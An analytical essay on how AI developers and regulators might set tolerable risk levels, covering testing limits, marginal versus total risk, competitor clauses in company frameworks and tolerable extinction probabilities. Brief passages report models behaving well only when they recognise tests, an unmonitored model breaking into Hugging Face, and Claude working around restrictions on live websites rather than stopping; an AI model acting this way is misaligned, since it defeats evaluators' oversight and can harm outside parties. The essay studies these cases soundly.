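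Short exchanges with a model are cheap, which gives AI developers an advantage over aircraft makers. At a tenth of a cent each, 3 billion would cost $3 million. But 3 billion long tasks would cost $150 billion at $50 each, the reported cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attack on a simulated network. Developers also need low failure rates because so many people use their models. At 100 million requests a day, a 1% failure rate means a million failures a day.

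Even a very large number of trials without a failure proves little if real use differs from the test. The rule of three assumes that the trials are a random sample of what people will ask. Someone who wants to misuse a model chooses requests deliberately, and may try hundreds of unusual ones until one works. If 1% of real requests are of an untested kind, the model could fail on every one of them and still have a perfect test record.

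The bound also fails if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those. Then only about 30 of 300 clean trials are evidence of its normal behaviour, and the bound rises from 1% to 10%. If the model recognises every test, the trials provide no bound, however many the developer runs.

### Two assumptions that failed in 2026

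OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do.

Anthropic let its models use the live internet in some evaluations, relying on restrictions to limit their actions. Its October 2026 report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, said that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

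Neither case shows how likely a catastrophe is. In both, the company underestimated the risk, but this may partly reflect which mistakes come to light, because a company that overestimates the risk and guards a model too closely has no incident to report. The cases do show that tests meant to measure the danger can themselves be dangerous.

### Confidence that nobody has stated

Collman and colleagues think companies claim to know more than they do. They wrote their critique for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of extreme danger from AI, and reviewed five company frameworks published between December 2023 and March 2025. None set a level of residual risk the company would accept or gave a method for estimating it. The researchers argue that a company that lists the dangers it can foresee and guards against those is implicitly treating everything else as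 negligible.

They would have each company estimate the chance that it has failed to anticipate a dangerous ability, the chance that its tests have missed one, and the chance that its safeguards are inadequate. These possibilities can matter more than the danger a company has measured. Suppose a company puts the risk of a disaster at 1 in 10,000, but there is a 5% chance that its tests missed a dangerous ability, in which case the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is

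0.95 × 1/10,000 + 0.05 × 1/100 ≈ 1/1,700

or six times the company's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the tests were wrong.

The companies have since replaced these frameworks, but the new versions still do not state a tolerable probability of harm. Collman and colleagues want companies to publish a number "even if that number is itself a guess", and they expect that an honest number would show that the work is too dangerous to continue. Someone who trusts the companies more could also support publication, because it would give the companies a chance to show that the critics are wrong.

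Jackson and colleagues argue that rough risk estimates can be useful even when experts differ 200-fold. The aim, they say, is to help people make reasonable decisions under uncertainty, and different risk models can support the same decision even when their estimates of the risk differ. If one model puts the yearly damage at $100 million and another at $10 billion, both may still show that screening customers would prevent more of it than extra monitoring. This is a good argument for using rough estimates to choose between safeguards, but a weaker one for using them to apply a limit of $1 billion, because one model would put the system below the limit and the other above it.

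Rough estimates can still show whether a risk is tolerable if they are all far above or all far below the limit. Forecasts from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 100 a year all exceed a limit of 1 in 100,000, so a regulator could act without knowing which forecaster was right.

### Asking insurers to price imaginary disasters

Companies have an interest in low estimates of their own risks, so some researchers want insurers to make the estimates instead. *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes copying an exercise that the US Treasury runs for terrorism. Each year the Treasury describes an imaginary attack in detail and asks insurers what it would cost them. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others launch a cyberattack on a large cloud provider. All but the smallest insurers in the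 relevant markets must answer. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

For AI, the scenarios might include a financial collapse or an attack on infrastructure. Part of this work has begun. In October 2026, the G7 finance ministers approved drills for AI cyberattacks on banks (Sellers, 2026, *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm*). Such drills help officials practise their response, but Carpenter and colleagues say that existing AI war games do not produce systematic estimates of total losses.

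*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) sets out the theory behind the proposal. It divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined and those that nobody has thought of yet. Writing new scenarios moves some of the last group into the second, where underwriters can estimate their likelihood and cost. This partly answers the complaint that companies ignore dangers they have not foreseen, though some dangers will always remain unimagined. The paper recommends keeping the scenario writers independent of the underwriters. It also argues that estimating the risk of a frightening scenario can calm people as well as alarm them, since the scenario may turn out to be very unlikely.

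One objection is that an AI catastrophe could be far larger than a terrorist attack, spread around the world and set off further disasters. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the exercise might have to be much larger. They reply that much of the damage would be of kinds insurers already study, whatever the cause, and that in 2001 many people considered terrorism uninsurable too.

A more important limitation for setting a risk threshold is that insurers in the terrorism exercise estimate what an attack would cost, but not how likely it is. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants caused losses of more than $240 billion. If the chance of that attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected loss is about $240 million a year, but if it is 1 in 1 million, the expected loss is about $240,000. *Dark Speculation* proposes that underwriters estimate the likelihood as well, but they have no more past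 AI catastrophes to learn from than anyone else. They may also have little money to lose by estimating the risk badly until insurers sell cover against these disasters. Allen (2026), in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, proposes four policies to build an AI insurance market in the United States.

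## Should a system be judged by total risk or by the risk it adds?

Specialists estimated a 0.3% chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, taking into account whatever AI they expected people to have by then. This is a **total risk**, the chance of a harm from all causes. A company deciding whether to release a model may care more about **marginal risk**, the difference between the risk with the model and the risk under some baseline. If the chance of an epidemic would be 0.3% with the model and 0.25% without it, the marginal risk is 0.05 percentage points.

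Koessler and colleagues think marginal risk is usually the better measure where AI worsens an existing danger, such as cyberattacks. They want companies to state the increase in absolute terms, because percentages can mislead. If 60,000 people in a country die of heart attacks each year and five die from shark attacks, a 5% rise in each means 3,000 more heart attack deaths a year, but only one more shark attack death every four years.

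### The choice of baseline

Suppose trained volunteers attack a simulated water company with the help of a developer's new model, and 12% of them succeed. The developer allows a new model to raise the success rate by at most 5 percentage points. The table uses invented figures to show how the baseline affects whether the model meets that limit.

| Baseline | Success rate under the baseline | Added by the new model | Verdict |
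|---|---|---|---|
| A world without AI (search engines and manuals only) | 2% | 10 points | Over the limit |
| Existing tools, including models anyone can download | 5% | 7 points | Over the limit |
| The company's previous model | 9% | 3 points | Within the limit |
| A competitor's model | 11% | 1 point | Within the limit |

Developers use all four baselines. OpenAI measures help with biological weapons against the tools of 2021, which is close to a world without AI. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the research centre GovAI, reports that Microsoft's framework counts models that anyone can download among existing tools. It also found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, referred in some way to competitors' models.

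*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) reviewed developers' policies and found them inconsistent about whether the baseline includes the most dangerous AI models already available. A reader who learns only that a model adds "little" risk therefore cannot tell whether it belongs in the first or last row of the table.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates the risk of each scenario without language models, then the risk they add, but notes that loss of control does not fit this pattern. Loss of control has no natural baseline, so for the first system able to escape its operators, the added risk equals the total risk.

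### Why count only the added risk?

If attackers can already download a model that is just as useful to them, a developer does little to stop them by withholding its own, and doctors, programmers and network defenders lose whatever benefits the new model would have brought them. As Williams and colleagues note, the EU's Code of Practice seems to accept a version of this argument for protection against theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model if he can download an equivalent one.

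A limit on total risk alone could also rule out models that reduce risk. Cybercrime already costs the world about $500 billion a year. If a government set the limit at $400 billion, no new model would meet it, not even one that helped banks cut their losses by $50 billion.

Supporters of the marginal approach can add that a developer controls only its own models, so it should be responsible only for the risk they add. Marginal risk is also easier to estimate than total risk, because a trial can measure how much a model helps volunteers even if nobody knows how many people will attempt a real attack.

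### Why a competitor's model may not cancel the risk

These arguments are weaker when the baseline is a competitor's model, because they assume that people who want to do harm would otherwise use that model just as successfully. Williams and colleagues doubt this. Attackers may not know that the other model would help them, or may find it difficult to switch, especially from a model on a company's servers to one they have to run themselves. They may also combine the two models, if one is better at planning and the other at writing code.

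The argument mostly fails for accidents. Suppose two companies each run a chatbot with 10 million users, and removing a safeguard from either chatbot would seriously harm one user in a million through bad medical advice. If the first company removes it, about 10 people are harmed. If the second company then does the same because the first already has, the number rises to 20. Loss of control is similar. If each of two systems has an independent 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is 1.99%.

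A company also has to judge its competitor's model correctly. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it could not say definitively whether its own model had crossed a threshold, and it knows far less about other companies' models. A company that overestimates what a competitor's model can do, or doesn't know about some of that model's safeguards, may relax its own safeguards when doing so adds a great deal of risk.

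Judging each model by its marginal risk can also excuse every model that poses the same danger. Meta's 2025 framework treated a model as critical only if a catastrophic scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two models could each give a terrorist everything he needed, neither would meet that definition, because without one he could use the other. Meta's current wording, "substantially contribute", could cover both.

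Courts have faced the same problem in asbestos cases. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a man works at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause his cancer. Each owner could argue that the man would have fallen ill without working at their mine, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold every owner liable.

The forum post *marginal risk is bs* compares AI developers to a virus laboratory whose poor security gives it a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. A reply gives an example with three AI developers, in which the total risk of disaster is 89.28% but the third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points, because the other two would probably cause the disaster without it. Since the risk a developer adds looks smaller as the risk from others grows, added risk alone cannot show whether a risk is tolerable.

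### Ten tolerable releases

Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose the chance of a cyberattack that kills 1,000 people is 0.5% a year before any AI model is available, and a society would tolerate a total of 2%. Each developer may add up to 0.25 percentage points to the risk that existed just before its model's release. If ten models are released and each adds 0.2 points, every developer stays within its limit, but the total risk reaches 2.5%.

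| Models released | Added by the latest model | Added since the start | Total yearly risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.5% |
| 1 | 0.2 points | 0.2 points | 0.7% |
| 7 | 0.2 points | 1.4 points | 1.9% |
| 8 | 0.2 points | 1.6 points | 2.1% |
| 10 | 0.2 points | 2.0 points | 2.5% |

Each release is within its own limit, but the eighth raises the total risk above 2%. By the tenth, the risk is five times its original level, and expected deaths have risen from 5 to 25 a year. The eighth developer did nothing worse than the first, so no single company is obviously at fault.

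Alaga and Chen warn that this can happen when developers compare their models with the most dangerous ones already available. Ziosi and colleagues add that risk across the industry can grow undetected, and that comparing models with competitors' may create a false sense of safety. They list how to measure this accumulated risk as an unsolved problem.

Raman and colleagues would avoid part of the problem by comparing new models with standard tools such as web search. They think it is wrong to compare a new model with every other available model, because some of those lack adequate safeguards and can cause significant harm. A developer that allows itself a small increase in risk with each new model also lacks the protection of the French railways' GAMAB rule, which permits no increase in overall risk.

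### Clauses about competitors

Some companies have written competitors' behaviour into their policies. The *Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI published in April 2025 covers the case where another developer releases a model with high or critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may adjust its own safeguards on three conditions:

- The change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
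- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain "more protective than the other AI developer", and it shares information to support this claim.

The last condition prevents two companies from undercutting each other indefinitely, but it lets every company weaken its safeguards almost to the level of the least careful one. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor's stop 60%. OpenAI could weaken its safeguards until they stop 61% and still meet that condition, though they would let through 39 times as many dangerous requests as before. Only the first condition would prevent this, and OpenAI itself would judge whether the increase in risk was "meaningful".

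Competitors can affect OpenAI's decisions even if it never uses the clause. Under the framework, its internal safety group should consider the risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI thus uses a fixed baseline for some questions and a moving one for others. In May 2026 OpenAI still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, but by August the company was rewriting it, as Constantin reported, so the clause may change.

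Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency" and after consulting governments. By May 2025 the condition was much broader. Williams and colleagues quote a passage in which Anthropic "might decide to lower" its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent measures. Anthropic reasoned that its own contribution to the risk "would be small", and promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government for regulation. Anthropic replaced that policy in February 2026, and the version in force since July covers this in an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors".

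Companies understandably want such clauses, because safeguards take time and money, and a company that keeps strict ones may lose customers to a less careful competitor without making anyone much safer. But the loss of safeguards can spread quickly, because one company that drops them gives all the others a reason to follow.

Koessler and colleagues point out that the danger is greater if companies also count models that competitors have not released yet. Suppose two companies each hold back a dangerous model, and each expects the other to release its model within a month. Each can conclude that its own release would add almost no risk, so both release, although neither would have done so alone.

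### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the rising baseline

The baseline moves fastest when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model scored zero on CyScenarioBench, a set of long hacking tasks, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models, available only through the developer's service, began to solve some of the tasks in early 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model, did so later that year.

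In October 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, and said it would publish the weights by 4 November. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data so that the model would not extend what freely available models can do. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with that material, 85.7% for an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and 33.3% for Kimi K3.

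Moonshot's model therefore scored 47.7 points above the company's previous model but 4.7 points below a competitor's. It was far more dangerous than the previous one, but it added no new level of hacking ability. Moonshot's precaution had some value, because the uncut version would have scored higher than any other open model in the comparison. Scoring below the competitor's model does not show that the risk is tolerable, though, because attackers can now choose between two powerful models or combine them.

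Open releases also affect how other companies' models are judged. Suppose a developer has a closed model that would score 80% on the same test. It would add 46.7 points compared with Kimi K3 but nothing compared with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A company can later strengthen a closed model's safeguards or withdraw the model, which would lower the baseline again. But an open model stays available, and people can train it further, perhaps restoring some of the skills that the developer removed.

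### A fixed date, a cap or a shared budget

One remedy is to measure every model against the same past date, as OpenAI does with the tools of 2021. In the ten-release example, a limit of 1.5 points above the starting level would have stopped the eighth model. But a fixed date becomes harder to use as time passes. Search engines now include AI, so trials that give volunteers only old tools are increasingly unrealistic. Defences also change, so an attack that would have worked in 2021 may fail today. Once free models have passed the limit, every equally capable new model also fails, even if withholding it would protect nobody.

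Developers could therefore publish one figure for the risk since a fixed date and another for the risk that the new model adds today. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers at least state which kind of baseline they use. Anthropic has moved in this direction with its regular risk reports. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the company aims in these reports to be candid about a model's absolute risk even when the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models.

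Governments could instead cap the total risk. This addresses accumulation directly, but it requires an estimate of the total, and forecasts of epidemic risk have differed 200-fold. Governments would also need a plan for when the risk reaches the cap. If open models alone push the total above it, stopping new releases will not bring the total down. Governments would have to reduce the risk in other ways, such as screening DNA orders or repairing vulnerable software. Alaga and Chen want developers to prepare to reduce the combined risk before it becomes unacceptable.

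A cap would also favour whoever releases first, unless developers shared it as a budget. In the example, society would tolerate an extra 1.5 points of risk, so five developers could have 0.3 points each. A company that withdrew a closed model could use its share again, while one that published a model's weights would have used its share permanently. Sharing the budget would give developers a reason to improve their safeguards, because a safer model would use less of it.

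Dividing the budget would be difficult. Equal shares would favour a company with few users over one whose model helps millions of people, and a new company would need a share that the others had already used. The total risk might also exceed the sum of the shares, since two models can be more dangerous together than separately. American regulators could set one combined limit for a rocket's dangers because those dangers all came from a single launch, whereas the risks of AI come from competing developers in different countries.

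OpenAI's proposed shared thresholds are less ambitious. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* reports the company's argument that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, also calls for governments to change developers' incentives and help monitor them. Shared thresholds would make it harder for companies to use each other as an excuse, but they would not limit total risk, because five models just below the same threshold can together add five times the risk of one. A budget would limit total risk only if some authority could refuse a release once the budget had run out. Otherwise, a developer outside the scheme could publish an open model that adds as much risk as the others had avoided.

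## Can any chance of human extinction be tolerable?

Governments can tighten most risk limits that turn out to be too loose. If AI-assisted cyberattacks killed more people than a limit allowed for, people could lower the limit and repair the software. Nobody could do that after human extinction, so some people conclude that no chance of it is tolerable. Others reply that people already live with a small chance of extinction, for example from asteroids, and that AI might save more lives than it puts at risk.

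### Compton's three in a million

In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether an atomic bomb might set off a nuclear reaction in the nitrogen of the air and burn up the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who directed the American bomb project's laboratory in Chicago. In 1959 the writer Pearl Buck reported in a magazine interview that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of catastrophe had been more than three in a million, but that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

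If the story is true, it is a rare case of someone in authority putting a number on a tolerable chance of ending the world, but there are good reasons to doubt it. Later accounts disagree on the figure. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) and Nautilus give three in a million, while Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives one in three million, which is nine times stricter. The physicists' report on the question argued that the reaction could not spread, but Kent found no probability in it and no basis for deriving one.

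Hans Bethe, who led the project's theoretical work, wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. He later suggested to Kent, through an intermediary, that Compton had made up the figure "off the top of his head". Bethe told Horgan that the idea was "absolute nonsense" and that Compton had never seen his calculations. Kent still thinks Compton probably gave the figure, because Compton never corrected Buck's article.

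Buck also quoted Compton as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. But Germany surrendered two months before the first test, in July 1945. HSE holds that people tolerate a risk for the sake of a benefit. On that view, a limit set for the race against Germany needed review by the time of the test, even though the war with Japan continued.

The physicists were right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, but bomb designers could be badly wrong about other things. In 1954 they expected the hydrogen bomb Castle Bravo to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 (Nielsen, *Which Future?*, 2026). The unexpected fallout caused many deaths.

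*AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reports that the physicist Max Tegmark and three of his students want AI companies to calculate the "Compton constant", the probability that an all-powerful AI escapes human control. This would be harder than answering Compton's question, because physicists could check that against well-established laws.

### Colliders and expected deaths

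In 1999 some people feared that a new particle collider at Brookhaven, a laboratory in New York State, might create a "killer strangelet", a hypothetical particle that would start a runaway reaction and consume the Earth. Physicists had strong theoretical reasons to think this impossible. They also pointed out that cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature, yet the Moon and the stars have survived. A panel at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, used such evidence to calculate that the chance of catastrophe over the collider's ten years was below 1 in 50 million. A review for Brookhaven gave several upper bounds, the weakest of which was 1 in 100,000 in the revised version.

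Kent multiplied these figures by the world population of 6 billion. The CERN bound allows for up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest Brookhaven bound allows for up to 60,000. He doubts that any government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people, and argues that a risk-averse society should consider the gamble at least as bad. The leader of the CERN panel called this multiplication "absurd", although HSE does the same multiplication when it values a safety valve at a chemical plant.

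The true risk from the collider may have been lower than the upper bound, and was zero if current theory is correct. But Kent argues that a bound on its own should reassure people only if they would go ahead knowing the risk was that high. The first version of the Brookhaven review said that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The reviewers removed such comments after Kent objected, but by his account the American government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version.

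Kent derived a stricter limit from British rules on radioactive waste, which reject any yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. An event that killed everyone would be about a billion times worse, so its yearly chance should be far below 10<sup>−15</sup>, or one in a quadrillion. He also wants society to agree on limits before anyone proposes a risky experiment, and to involve experts who have no stake in the result.

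### Extending the British accident line

HSE's limit for a major industrial site, 1 in 5,000 a year for accidents that kill 50 or more people, leads to a similar calculation. With a slope of −1, the limit for an event that kills all 8 billion people is

1/5,000 × 50/8,000,000,000 = 1.25 × 10<sup>−12</sup> a year

or about 1 in 800 billion. This would permit 0.01 expected deaths a year, the same as the original limit does for 50 deaths.

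The precision is misleading because the limit depends on the chosen slope. A slope of −2 would make the limit 160 million times stricter than a slope of −1 does. Kent also started from a British safety rule, but his limit is about 1,250 times stricter than the one from HSE's line at a slope of −1.

Natural risks would also exceed the extended limit. Kent cites an estimate that an asteroid 10 kilometres wide hits the Earth about once in 100 million years. If such an impact had a 10% to 100% chance of wiping out humanity, the yearly risk of extinction would be 800 to 8,000 times the limit.

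No developer could show that it had met such a limit. Suppose there is only a one in a million chance that the argument for an AI system's safety contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year. The combined risk is one in a billion a year, which is 800 times the limit. Castle Bravo suggests that one in a million is far too low an estimate of the chance that experts have made a mistake.

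The line also covers only single events, so it could miss smaller harms that each stay below it but together cause a collapse. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that AI could cause many such harms, including misinformation and economic disruption, which weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse irreversibly.

The calculation shows only that anyone who accepts HSE's limit for 50 deaths, and thinks a death in an extinction matters at least as much as one in a factory explosion, needs a special reason to tolerate a 1% chance of extinction. The usual reason is that AI's benefits could be far greater than a factory's.

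### When the gamble pays

On the simplest cost-benefit view, a society should build a dangerous AI system if

chance of survival × value of the future with AI > value of the future without it

If AI would make the future twice as valuable, an extinction risk of up to 50% would be worth taking. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models this choice economically and gives much lower figures under some assumptions. In the model, AI raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time, immediate chance of killing everyone. The table shows the highest chance worth accepting.

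| Risk aversion | Faster growth only | Infinite income at once | Faster growth, and the death rate halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Risk aversion here measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people become richer. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times an average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. If risk aversion is 2, infinite income would raise the value of that year only from six times current yearly consumption to seven. Even someone with no other prospect of becoming richer should therefore accept at most a 1 in 7 chance of death in exchange for infinite income. The figure in the table is half of that because incomes would have grown without AI.

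If risk aversion is 1 or less, the value of income has no ceiling, and any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite income. Jones finds this unappealing, and many economists use a risk aversion above 1.

A simpler version of the model is just as sensitive to the size of the danger. With a risk aversion of 1 and a 1% chance of extinction for each year of AI-driven growth, society should continue for 40 years and accept a total risk of about one in three. If the yearly chance is 2%, it should not start at all. Jones says both probabilities are "completely made up".

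Longer lives raise the cut-offs so much because they offset early death directly, whereas extra money matters less as people get richer. Jones assumes that AI would halve the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, but the table compares AI with a world that gets no such medical progress. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, co-author of a leading AI textbook, told Handelsblatt (2026) that many of the promised benefits do not require human-level general AI, citing specialised models that predict the shapes of proteins. If safer tools like these could halve the death rate alone, Jones's formula with a risk aversion of 2 would give a cut-off of about 4% instead of 29%. AI should therefore be compared with the best safer alternative.

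Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out the option of waiting until AI is safer. Houlden (2024) extended it to include pauses, and corrected code from 2025 shows that a pause is sometimes the best choice.

### Bostrom's risky surgery

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a much higher figure by considering only people who are already alive. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. People have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence cured ageing and kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400. Launching it would increase life expectancy if

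(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would add centuries of life. If it added only 20 years, the same comparison would give a limit of 33%. Discounting, which makes benefits count for less the later they arrive, also lowers the limit. At the 3% annual rate Bostrom uses in several of his models, the break-even risk in the simple choice would fall from 97% to about 44%. Bostrom also notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once.

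Bostrom does not recommend launching at a 97% risk, since waiting may be better. Suppose the risk is 10% today and a year of safety work would cut it to 9%. In Bostrom's model, each person has a 1 in 40 chance of dying during that year, so waiting gives a 0.975 × 0.91 = 88.7% chance of reaching the long life, compared with 90% for launching now. If the work would cut the risk to 5%, waiting would give a 92.6% chance and be the better choice.

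However, the model probably overestimates the harm of a short delay. It uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, but Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 0.8% of the population a year. At that rate, waiting a year gives a 90.3% chance of survival even if it cuts the risk only from 10% to 9%, which is slightly better than the 90% chance from launching now.

For a wide range of assumptions, Bostrom finds it best to develop AI quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full use, because researchers could learn most about safety once they had the real system to study. This advice works only if the developer can pause and the system is safe to keep in a laboratory. The mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's paper as a case for speeding up AI, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

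### Gambles that end the game

An insurer can take thousands of small risks because the gains from most of them pay for the losses from a few. Humanity cannot average out the risk of extinction this way, because it cannot recover from losing once. Suppose it faces a series of gambles, each with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of doubling the value of the future. Each gamble passes the cost-benefit test. After ten gambles, the expected value of the future is 357 times higher, but the chance that humanity has survived is only 35%. After 50, the chance of survival is about 0.5%, although the expected value is higher still.

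The CERN panel overlooked how small risks accumulate. It wrote that, given its upper bound on the risk, the Brookhaven collider could safely run for 500 million years. As Kent noted, the bound was consistent with a high probability that the collider would destroy the Earth in that time. If the true risk had equalled the bound, the probability would have been about 63%.

Someone who favours the gamble can argue that building superintelligence may be a one-time risk, while waiting carries a risk that repeats every year. If other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, a century without superintelligence has about a 9.5% chance of ending in extinction. A single 5% risk would be better if it removed those dangers for good. But this holds only if AI removes the other dangers instead of adding to them, and if society can't make AI safer in the meantime. The ruin argument is therefore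 a strong reason to limit the total risk over time instead of judging each gamble separately, though it does not rule out every risk. A limit of 1 in 1,000 over a century, for example, allows an average of about 1 in 100,000 per year.

### People who do not exist yet

Extinction would also prevent every future life. Kent assumes that Earth could support 10 billion people at a time for another billion years. If each lives for a century, that makes 10<sup>17</sup> lives. Counting them as equal to present lives lowers his limit from 10<sup>−15</sup> to 10<sup>−22</sup> a year. Bostrom himself found in 2003 that if future people count, even very long delays can be justified when they make extinction less likely.

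But future people would also gain if AI succeeds, so concern for them can support either extreme caution or an extreme gamble. In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future lowers the tolerable risk of extinction if AI only makes people richer. With a risk aversion of 2, the highest acceptable risk in exchange for infinite income falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, that limit rises to about 91%, because so many future people would live longer.

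Cremer and Kemp (2024), in *Democratising Risk*, question whether extinction policy should rest on such calculations at all. They object that these rely on moral views that most people probably do not share, and cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, who judge actions by their results. The estimates of future lives that they quote range from 10<sup>16</sup>, if humanity stays on Earth, to 10<sup>58</sup> simulated minds across the universe. With the larger number, Kent's method would give a limit of about 10<sup>−63</sup> a year, which no safety measure could satisfy. The British rules on radioactive waste use a simpler principle. They give people in the future at least as much protection as people alive now, so the level of protection does not depend entirely on how many future people there will be.

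### Risks that nobody agreed to

Unlike a patient who chooses to have an operation, most people have no say over whether a company builds superintelligence. Russell compares the race to build it to Russian roulette (Fortune, 2026). On this view, even a gamble with good odds is wrong if the developers take it on behalf of everyone else. HSE reasons similarly about its intolerable band.

Bostrom would reply that delay also harms people who have not agreed to it. The old and the sick have less to lose from a launch and may not live to see a later one, and people in poverty have more to gain from a successful one. Their interests conflict with those of young, healthy and comfortable people. Requiring everyone's consent would also rule out nearly every public decision, including a ban on AI.

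Still, letting someone die of an illness is different from killing them with a new technology, even if they consented to neither, and most legal systems treat the two very differently. The consent argument may not justify giving every person a veto, but it makes it hard to defend a company that decides on its own what risk everyone faces.

### Russell's limit and the demand for zero

Russell wants developers to prove before release that the risk of losing control is below a strict limit, but his figures for an acceptable risk of extinction vary. According to Koch in *Germansplaining*, he told a conference in Munich that people accept a one in a million yearly risk of a nuclear meltdown and might accept a one in 100 million risk of extinction from AI. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he put the acceptable risk of a meltdown at one in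 10 million a year and of extinction at between one in 100 million and one in a billion. He told Handelsblatt that the acceptable risk of extinction was presumably zero.

His nuclear figures are stricter than some regulators' limits. For existing American reactors, the NRC's limit for serious core damage is 1 in 10,000 a year, 100 to 1,000 times looser than his. But his limit for extinction is surprisingly lenient. A yearly chance of 1 in 100 million means 80 expected deaths a year in a population of 8 billion, 8,000 times as many as HSE's line would allow at a slope of −1.

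The figure is close to the natural risk from asteroids, and some physicists used that comparison to defend the collider. Kent rejects this defense because an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. He points out that if an industry killed 10,000 people a year, nobody would excuse it just because far more die of natural causes.

A limit of zero is easier to defend morally, but no developer could prove that it had met it. Stopping AI would not bring the total risk to zero either, because nuclear war and asteroids would remain. Bostrom also lists several ways a pause could add to the danger. For example, work might move to secret or military projects, or computing power might keep growing during the pause, making later progress sudden and harder to control. These outcomes are uncertain, and a pause could equally give researchers time to make AI safer, but anyone who demands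 zero risk from AI has to count the risks of stopping it too.

Zero tolerance can work better as a rule about evidence. Russell signed a letter calling for a halt to the most advanced AI. He says the halt was meant to last only until developers knew how to make such systems safe, in a way that convinced the scientific community and had broad public support. Such a rule doesn't require a probability, but someone must still decide when the evidence is good enough.

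### One in ten against one in 100 million

The next table compares the proposed limits. The last column multiplies each one by today's population of 8 billion.

| Source of the limit | Highest tolerable chance of extinction | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Kent, from radiation rules | 1 in 1 quadrillion a year | 0.000008 a year |
| HSE's accident line, extended at a slope of −1 | 1 in 800 billion a year | 0.01 a year |
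| Russell | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million a year | 8 to 80 a year |
| Compton, as Buck reported | 3 in 1 million, once | 24,000 |
| Jones, risk aversion of 3, faster growth only | 1.9%, once | 152 million |
| Jones, risk aversion of 2, death rate halves | 29%, once | 2.3 billion |
| Bostrom's simplest model | 97%, once | 7.8 billion |

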